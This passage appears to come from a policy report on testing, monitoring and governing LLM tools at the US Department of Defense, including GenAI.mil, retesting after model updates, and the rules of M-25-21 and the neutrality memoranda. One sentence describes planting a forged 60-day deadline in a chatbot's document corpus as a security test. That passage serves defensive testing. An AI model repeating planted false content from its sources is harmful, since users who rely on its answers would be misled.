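| 1 June 2027 | Complete the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Disband the team, after choosing a successor |

The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and time periods for validating models. The team must also match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the use, so a tool for polishing slides should need less evidence to pass than one that answers questions about enlistment.

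DoD does not appear to have announced that it established the team by 1 June 2026. It may have done so without announcing it, since the statute requires DoD only to brief the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of each step. The statute does not require DoD to publish the assessments either.

A policy tool counts as "major" if the system meets three conditions. It must support military activities or functions of the department, which expressly include administration and human resources. It must have at least 500 users a year. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system categorised as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil easily meets the first two conditions and probably meets the third, given how much controlled information passes through it.

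The agents that staff build on the platform are a harder case. If DoD treats each agent as a separate system, few will reach 500 users. The platform has 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 agents, so even if every user used one agent, at most 3,400 agents could have 500 users. If DoD assesses the platform as a whole, it could test the underlying models thoroughly and still miss an agent that has an outdated regulation in its files.

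CDAO also has a potential conflict of interest. It runs GenAI.mil, and its head leads the assessment team, acts as the functional lead for business systems that use AI, and issues guidance on commercial models. CDAO knows the platform best, but good results would be more credible from an outside assessor, who would probably also be more willing to report bad ones.

### Staff and audits

CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring", according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026. In February 2026 the division had filled three of its 10 posts. According to Military Times, CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring, and 29 of the 64 tasks in DoD's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April.

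GAO also surveyed officials from 10 AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included target identification and surveillance, and some were at an early stage, so this is only indirect evidence about policy tools. The concern may still apply to them, because an office that helps travellers with claims is unlikely to have more testers than a targeting programme.

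Lessons from one AI purchase may not reach the next. In a separate report on AI purchases across government, GAO found that DoD was not prepared to collect such lessons, including those about test requirements, because its policies did not require it to. An office that learned from experience to demand advance notice of model changes would have no standard way to tell other offices.

### Retesting when something changes

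A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and documents tested. Google, OpenAI and Starshield AI supply models to GenAI.mil and will replace them from time to time. A new version may be better overall but still get some questions wrong that the old one got right.

The efficient way to check an updated model is to ask it and the old version the same questions. Suppose the new model corrects 12 of the old one's errors on a set of 300 questions but makes nine new ones. Its accuracy has risen by one percentage point, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The nine new errors may matter more than the gain, because staff who have learned to rely on the chatbot for those questions have no reason to start checking its answers.

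Agents can also start giving wrong answers when nothing about them changes. An officer might build one in March with a copy of the travel instruction in its files. If the policy owner amends the instruction in June, the agent will keep giving its old answers, some of which will now be false. A retest in July would not reveal the errors if the tester still used the reference answers from March. The policy owner's office would have to flag every test question that depends on an amended paragraph.

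Fully retesting every agent is impossible. Putting 300 questions to each of 100,000 agents would produce 30 million answers. Marking them at two minutes each would take a million hours, which is more than a year's work for 500 people, and the next model might be released before they finished.

Most agents probably don't need this testing. One that turns an officer's notes into slides can do limited harm, and the officer will see the result. The priority should be agents that answer other people's questions about rules. Suppose there are 1,000 of these. Software could run the saved questions through the old and new versions and pass on only the answers whose substance had changed. If one answer in 10 changed, experts would need 1,000 hours to read the 30,000 changed answers. That would take one person about six months, or several people a few weeks.

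To do this, DoD needs to know which agents those are. According to GAO, the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, a count too low to list each agent separately. DoD could ask builders to register any agent they share, along with its purpose, its source documents and the name of someone who will keep those documents current. An agent could then expire automatically if its owner leaves.

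Offices also need to monitor tools between tests, because questions change and nobody can anticipate them all. Having the policy owner's staff check a random sample of real answers each week is better than relying on complaints, since users report only the errors they notice.

Suppose a policy office checks 50 answers a week from a tool that is normally wrong 3% of the time, and investigates whenever it finds five or more errors. Chance alone would trigger an investigation slightly less than once a year. If the true error rate tripled to 9%, the check would have a 47% chance of detecting the change in any given week and about a 92% chance within four weeks. At three minutes per answer, the check would take two and a half hours a week, which most policy offices could probably manage for an important tool.

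Errors in one office can also warn others. A House subcommittee's draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee. If Congress enacts it, the programme's usefulness will depend largely on the definition of an incident. A leak of personal data by a chatbot would surely qualify, but a wrong answer about a travel deadline might not, even if hundreds of people received it.

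### What the rules for AI-written code could teach

DoD already has stricter rules for code written by LLMs than for policy analysis written by them. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in effect since 8 September 2026, treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". Developers remain fully accountable for it and must review and test it much as they would code written by hand. A person must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that staff could be blamed if things go wrong.

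Policy text arguably needs these safeguards more than code does. A programmer can run automated tests on new code and often see within seconds that something has broken. If "must report" becomes "should report" in a published manual, nothing breaks right away, and the office may discover the error only months later, when a commander does not report a loss and cites the manual.

The instruction also requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. A similar record for policy documents could be a few lines in the file, giving the model and version, the date of the corpus and the sections that the LLM drafted. If somebody later discovered that one version regularly dropped exceptions, DoD could find and recheck every document drafted with it. Without such a record, it would have to search all its recent policy or rely on the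 affected offices to remember which model they had used.

Public affairs offers a closer precedent, a July 2025 instruction described by ExecutiveGov. Under it, DoD components should plan how staff will oversee and approve the output of generative AI before using the technology to produce information for the public. Errors in policy documents can do more than embarrass the department, as a press release with a wrong date might, because a wrong date in an instruction can bind people for years.

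Review alone is not enough for code either. DoD acknowledges in its Code.mil guidance that generative AI introduces new forms of error and shifts developers "from creators to reviewers". Policy staff face the same change without automated tests.

The software instruction may already cover some policy tools directly. Its "Reliable AI" paragraph requires components to set measurable benchmarks for each "AI-enabled capability", verify them before deployment and monitor them in operation. A travel chatbot seems to qualify, and the instruction applies to nearly all DoD software. But the paragraph is in a section on AI in software development, so a chatbot's owner could argue that it covers only tools for writing code. DoD's chief information officer, who owns the policy, could clarify the scope in one sentence. If the broader reading is right, an office that releases a chatbot without a benchmark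 is violating the instruction.

### Speed and assurance

Testing takes time, and DoD wants new models quickly. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Courtney (2026) notes that the January 2026 AI strategy calls for new models within 30 days of their public release, but an authority to operate routinely takes three to six months to obtain. According to Edwards, Cameron Stanley has said that getting one can take up to two years, by which time a model may be obsolete.

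These delays can cause errors as well as inconvenience. If an old model gets 6% of 10,000 monthly questions wrong and its replacement would get 3% wrong, a three-month delay causes 900 avoidable errors. But nobody knows before testing whether the new model is better on these questions. If it gets 9% wrong, releasing it untested adds 300 errors a month until someone notices.

Courtney proposes matching the procedure to the risk. Weapons and other safety-critical AI would go through full testing, and tools such as logistics software would get a 15-day review that draws on tests by other services. Chatbots, document summarisers and administrative tools would need only an automated check of security and performance, completed within 72 hours. Courtney acknowledges that the paper does not estimate the cost of these procedures.

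The 72-hour limit is more realistic than it sounds if the test already exists. Software can put 300 saved questions to a new model within hours. At three minutes per answer, experts then need 15 hours to mark them all, which two people could do in a day. Preparing the reference answers takes longer. If policy owners need half an hour to agree on each one, 300 answers take 150 hours, but they do most of that work only once. An office that prepares its questions before the next model appears could therefore test it thoroughly and still meet the 30-day target.

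The weakness in Courtney's scheme is that it sorts tools partly by type, and a chatbot is not necessarily low-risk. Recruiting staff can use the same model to edit a farewell speech and to check whether an applicant is eligible to enlist. Sorting by use would be safer. The speech needs no test, but the enlistment question needs one with reference answers from the policy owner.

Testers also need to check security and accuracy together at some point. Courtney warns that DoD tests them through separate processes, so a system could perform well in ordinary use and still be easy to attack. A travel chatbot might answer all 300 questions correctly from a clean corpus but repeat a forged 60-day deadline once someone planted it there. Testers could check for this by adding a few forged or altered documents to the test corpus.

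Courtney also complains that each service sets its own standard of evidence, so one service's test carries no formal weight with another. Separate standards make some sense for weapons, since a sonar classifier and an aircraft tracker work in very different conditions, but less for DoD-wide policy. A DoD instruction on travel has one policy owner and one set of correct answers, whether a soldier or a sailor asks. The services could share a core test on DoD issuances, and each could then add questions about its own regulations.

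## Rules on use, exemptions and accountability

The 30-day target for new models comes from Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Offices that buy, test or use policy tools must follow that memorandum as well as service rules, White House memorandums and older laws on how the government makes decisions, and these requirements overlap.

### Speed and barriers

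Under the strategy, CDAO must measure how quickly seven lead projects, including GenAI.mil, put software into use, and must report the results to the deputy secretary every month. It must also measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect the mission. DoD will mainly use these two measures to decide which systems to fund and which to drop. "Mission impact" could include accuracy, but the strategy sets no measure of error. A travel chatbot with 10,000 users and a 9% error rate could therefore get more funding than one with 2,000 users and a 2% error rate.

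The strategy is ambiguous about testing. It orders DoD to eliminate "blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation. This could mean removing whatever slows testing, such as a shortage of testers, or removing tests that slow releases. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading.

A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It could presumably waive DoD's own instruction on benchmarks for AI-enabled software, but not the assessments that Congress ordered in section 1533. A legal commentary, *Governance as a "Blocker"*, argues that this power is growing while retirements, buyouts and job cuts remove the acquisition staff needed to use it well. It calls this combination a risk to the integrity of procurement.

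Hegseth answers that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This argument is easier to defend for battlefield software, where an enemy may be moving faster, than for a chatbot that tells a captain when to file a travel claim.

### Marine Corps and Navy rules

The services soon made GenAI.mil their standard platform. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), a message signed on 21 January, allows Marines, civilian staff and contractors to use it on government equipment. A command needs approval from the deputy commandant for information to buy or build a separate tool. A Navy Department memorandum of 28 January made the platform compulsory. *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI* (Edwards, 2026) reports that all the department's organisations had to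 move to it by 30 April.

The two orders seem to conflict. The message allows Marines to keep using other approved systems, such as CamoGPT. But the Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy, whose memorandum is newer and has higher authority. As Edwards describes it, the memorandum requires all users in the department to switch. The Navy may have made an exception that Edwards doesn't mention.

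Both orders allow controlled unclassified information on the platform and prohibit personal and health information. The Marine message also prohibits classified information. A Marine recruiter may therefore ask which waiver applies to "an applicant with one felony conviction", but may not upload the applicant's court record. This protects the applicant's privacy but can reduce accuracy, because a recruiter who summarises the record may leave out the detail that decides the case.

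The message makes everyone responsible for "critically evaluating and verifying any output" before official use, but it doesn't explain what verification involves. A Marine might check the cited regulation on the official site or just ask the same chatbot whether it is sure, and only the first check is independent of the tool. Edwards mentions no such duty in the Navy memorandum, although the memorandum or other Navy guidance may contain one.

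Users are also accountable for anything they produce with the platform, including an invented citation that nobody checked. Holding them accountable seems less fair if the platform supplied a superseded instruction that looked current, or if a manager allowed five hours for a report that needed 15. The message relies on earlier guidance that, according to the Marine Corps' *Communicating the Release of USMC Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also sets expectations for developers and system owners, so users may not be solely to blame.

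### High-impact uses under M-25-21

Stricter rules apply when AI affects people's rights or benefits. Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, health, safety, and access to employment or critical government services.

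Vought lists 15 kinds of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the output is a principal basis for their actions. The list includes decisions on critical federal benefits and on federal hiring, pay, promotion and discipline. An official can rebut the presumption in writing. Having a person approve each decision does not by itself remove a use from the category.

If a clerk searches for the rule on survivors' benefits, reads it and applies it to a claim, the clerk's own reading is the basis for the decision, so the search is not high-impact. If the clerk instead copies a chatbot's answer into the refusal letter, that answer probably becomes a principal basis for the decision, even if the same software ran the search.

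Suppose a retired sergeant applies for combat-related special compensation, a monthly payment for some disabled retirees. A tool recommends refusal, and an official signs the letter. DoD should presume that this use is high-impact. If the Navy's ban on personal and health information applied, DoD would also have to run the tool somewhere other than GenAI.mil, because the tool has to read the sergeant's file.

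M-25-21 requires seven practices for a tool like this:

| Practice | How it could apply to the compensation tool |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Staff run it on past claims with known outcomes; if they cannot inspect the model, they submit cases and mark the answers |
| Impact assessment | The office documents the tool's purpose, data, costs and effects; someone in DoD who did not help develop it reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk |
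| Monitoring | Staff repeat the tests and review real cases, especially after the rules or the model change |
| Training | Caseworkers learn how this particular tool tends to fail |
| Human oversight | An official can overrule the recommendation |
| Appeal | The sergeant can get a timely review by a person |
| Feedback | Caseworkers and applicants can report problems |

These practices resemble the tests a careful policy office would run anyway, but they set no minimum level of performance. An agency must plan to stop using a tool that is not performing "at an appropriate level", and the agency decides what level is appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the practices, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

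A small, temporary pilot is exempt from these practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular tool if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify it again every year.

The recruiters' chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, is a borderline case. It only answers questions, and an applicant can ask another recruiter. But if a recruiter turns someone away because of its answer, the output has affected that person's access to employment.

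An office can measure how far officials rely on a tool by having a second group decide the same files without seeing its recommendations. Suppose the tool recommends refusing 100 claims, and officials who see the recommendations refuse 98 while the second group refuses 80. The recommendations have probably changed about 18 outcomes, and the office would struggle to argue that they were merely background information. If the second group also refuses 98, the recommendations may just match what officials would have decided anyway.

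### What DoD is exempt from

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Under federal law, these include systems that handle classified information or serve purposes such as intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. Systems critical to a military mission also count, unless they do routine administrative work such as payroll, finance, logistics or personnel management. The compensation tool would almost certainly be administrative, so M-25-21 would apply to it.

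GenAI.mil is harder to classify, because staff can use the same chatbot to write a leave policy and to plan an operation. Its Level 5 authorisation doesn't show which kind of system it is, because either kind can have one. DoD does not appear to have said publicly which rules it applies to the platform. Hegseth also wants it on classified networks, where M-25-21 would not apply. The same question about a sergeant's pay could then fall under different rules depending on which network a clerk used.

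DoD has a separate exemption from the yearly public inventory of AI uses that other agencies must produce, but this does not excuse it from the seven practices. It must still publish summaries of its waivers and of any decision that a listed use is not high-impact, as far as the law allows. Without an inventory, outsiders cannot tell whether a short list of waivers reflects good compliance or a failure to identify high-impact tools.

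For national security systems, Vought refers agencies to other policies, including DoD's 2022 responsible AI plan, which was still far from complete in April. The plan is based on six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The memorandum also has less force than an issuance. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told KJZZ that it was "not a department instruction". Four of the 10 project officials GAO surveyed said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets.

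On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced the previous administration's policy for these systems with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), the new policy calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. It also prohibits the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the policy gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

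### The neutrality rules

Trump's Executive Order 14319 of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two principles for LLMs that agencies, including DoD, procure. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

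*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025, memorandum M-26-04) explains how to write these principles into contracts. Its first footnote wrongly gives the executive order's number as 14139, which shows that people also make citation errors. The memorandum took effect on 11 December 2025 and expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. It excludes national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

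Agencies must request four items from every supplier of an LLM, and may request others:

| Evidence | Request | What it shows about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Required | Nothing |
| Model, system or data card | Required | Possibly scores on general benchmarks |
| Tutorials or user guides | Required | Nothing directly |
| A way to report outputs that break the principles | Required | Individual errors that users notice |
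| Results of bias tests | Optional | Whether answers lean one way, not whether they are right |
| Scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy | Optional | Possibly accuracy on the supplier's own questions |
| Features that cite sources | Optional | Nothing, but they make answers easier to check |

A supplier could provide all four required items without showing that its model can answer a single question about DoD policy.

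DoD issued its own contracting guidance on 20 October 2026, in a memorandum by John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy office. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump's 'truth-seeking'*, describes three templates. The first is a memorandum in which the office that needs the model chooses what evidence to request. The second is solicitation text that tells bidders what to submit, and the third is contract language. DoD components must follow the President's order and M-26-04, but they can adapt the templates to the context and risk of each purchase.

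Under the guidance, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output may have violated the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. The requirements also apply to subcontractors. They are meant to be material terms of the contract, which gives DoD grounds to act if a supplier refuses to fix a problem.

It is unclear how this procedure would handle ordinary mistakes. A wrong travel deadline is an untruthful answer to a factual question, so it arguably violates the truth-seeking principle. But if DoD left the superseded 2021 instruction in the corpus, the model has accurately repeated what DoD gave it, and a complaint to the supplier would not correct the files. Fifteen business days is also a long time to leave a wrong answer uncorrected.

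The administration presents the principles as a way to get reliable models without hidden political agendas. This concern is reasonable for policy work, because an official comparing options should know if the developer has biased the answer. The disclosure rules also give agencies information that suppliers might otherwise withhold.

Critics doubt that anyone can apply the neutrality principle consistently. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent 'woke AI'* cites a Stanford paper that calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". It also mentions other experts who see the order as a way for the administration to control what information people get from AI. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, warns that officials could apply the guidance's broad wording unevenly, which could deter smaller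 contractors.

EPIC (2026) and three other groups asked the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, to remove the "unbiased AI" terms from its draft contract conditions, arguing that they were ill-defined. They welcomed the agency's decision to drop a clause that would have required AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes". By contrast, Hegseth's strategy gave DoD officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services.

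The principle on truth deserves less scepticism than the one on neutrality, because it is easier to check. The policy owner can say whether an answer about a travel deadline is true, while people will go on arguing about what counts as neutral. An office could use the first template to request accuracy scores and then run its own saved questions on the model, though M-26-04 does not require this.

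### Reasons, comments and records

Decisions made with AI must meet the same legal tests as other decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that denies a written application must generally state its grounds briefly, and a court can set aside an arbitrary decision. The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation. Saying that an AI tool recommended the decision would not meet that requirement.

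Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, a rule from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). If a letter refusing a sergeant's request relies on a paragraph that an LLM invented, DoD's lawyers generally cannot defend the refusal by citing a better paragraph once he sues. This check is weaker for matters such as assignments and promotions, where judges give the armed forces more latitude.

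The act also requires agencies to publish most proposed rules and invite comments, but it exempts rules that involve a military function and, separately, rules on agency personnel, benefits and contracts. Another statute does require public comment on significant purchasing rules. DoD can therefore issue many rules without any outsider reading the draft. Outsiders found most of the invented references in the government and consultants' reports described earlier, so DoD loses a useful check when it relies on an exemption. It must still have good reasons for the rules it adopts.

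Anyone trying to reconstruct those reasons later will depend on the records. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their policies and decisions adequately. The National Archives' regulations require them to keep working papers that staff circulated for official purposes if the papers contain unique information that helps explain a decision. A chatbot's comparison of two depots would probably qualify if an officer sent it to colleagues for comment, but a request to fix the grammar would not. GenAI.mil keeps chat histories, but these are of little use to an auditor who doesn't know a chat took place. The officer should put the important prompts and answers in the official file.

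### What Congress can ask

Congressional committees can call officials to testify, demand the files behind a report or ask GAO to audit it. Federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a document that an agency must submit to Congress. An official who overlooked an invented figure would not normally be guilty of this crime.

No federal statute appears to require DoD to disclose that AI helped write a report to Congress, and no pending bill appears to propose this. Congress could add a disclosure requirement to the provision that orders a particular report. DoD's reports to Congress usually include an estimate of what they cost to prepare, and a line naming the model and the sections it drafted could go next to that estimate. Committees might also use the cost estimates to check claims about time saved. If AI cut the work on a yearly report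 from 200 hours to five, the labour cost should fall sharply from one year's report to the next.

### Rules in Europe and Canada

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A recruitment tool that a defence ministry shares with the interior ministry would therefore be covered for its civilian use. It is less clear whether hiring civilian clerks counts as an exclusively military purpose when only the defence ministry uses the tool.

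British government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. The exemptions broadly follow freedom of information law, so the Ministry of Defence can withhold details to protect national security. A tool for assessing veterans' compensation claims would probably need a record, while a search tool that only staff use probably would not. The ministry's own directive, JSP 936, also applies to its AI.

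Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to publish an impact assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. For all but the lowest-impact systems, they must also tell the people affected that the decision involves automation. As issued in 2019, the directive exempted national security systems. M-25-21 gives the retired sergeant a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, but doesn't expressly require anyone to tell him that a tool recommended the refusal. He may therefore appeal without knowing that he needs to challenge the tool's reasoning.
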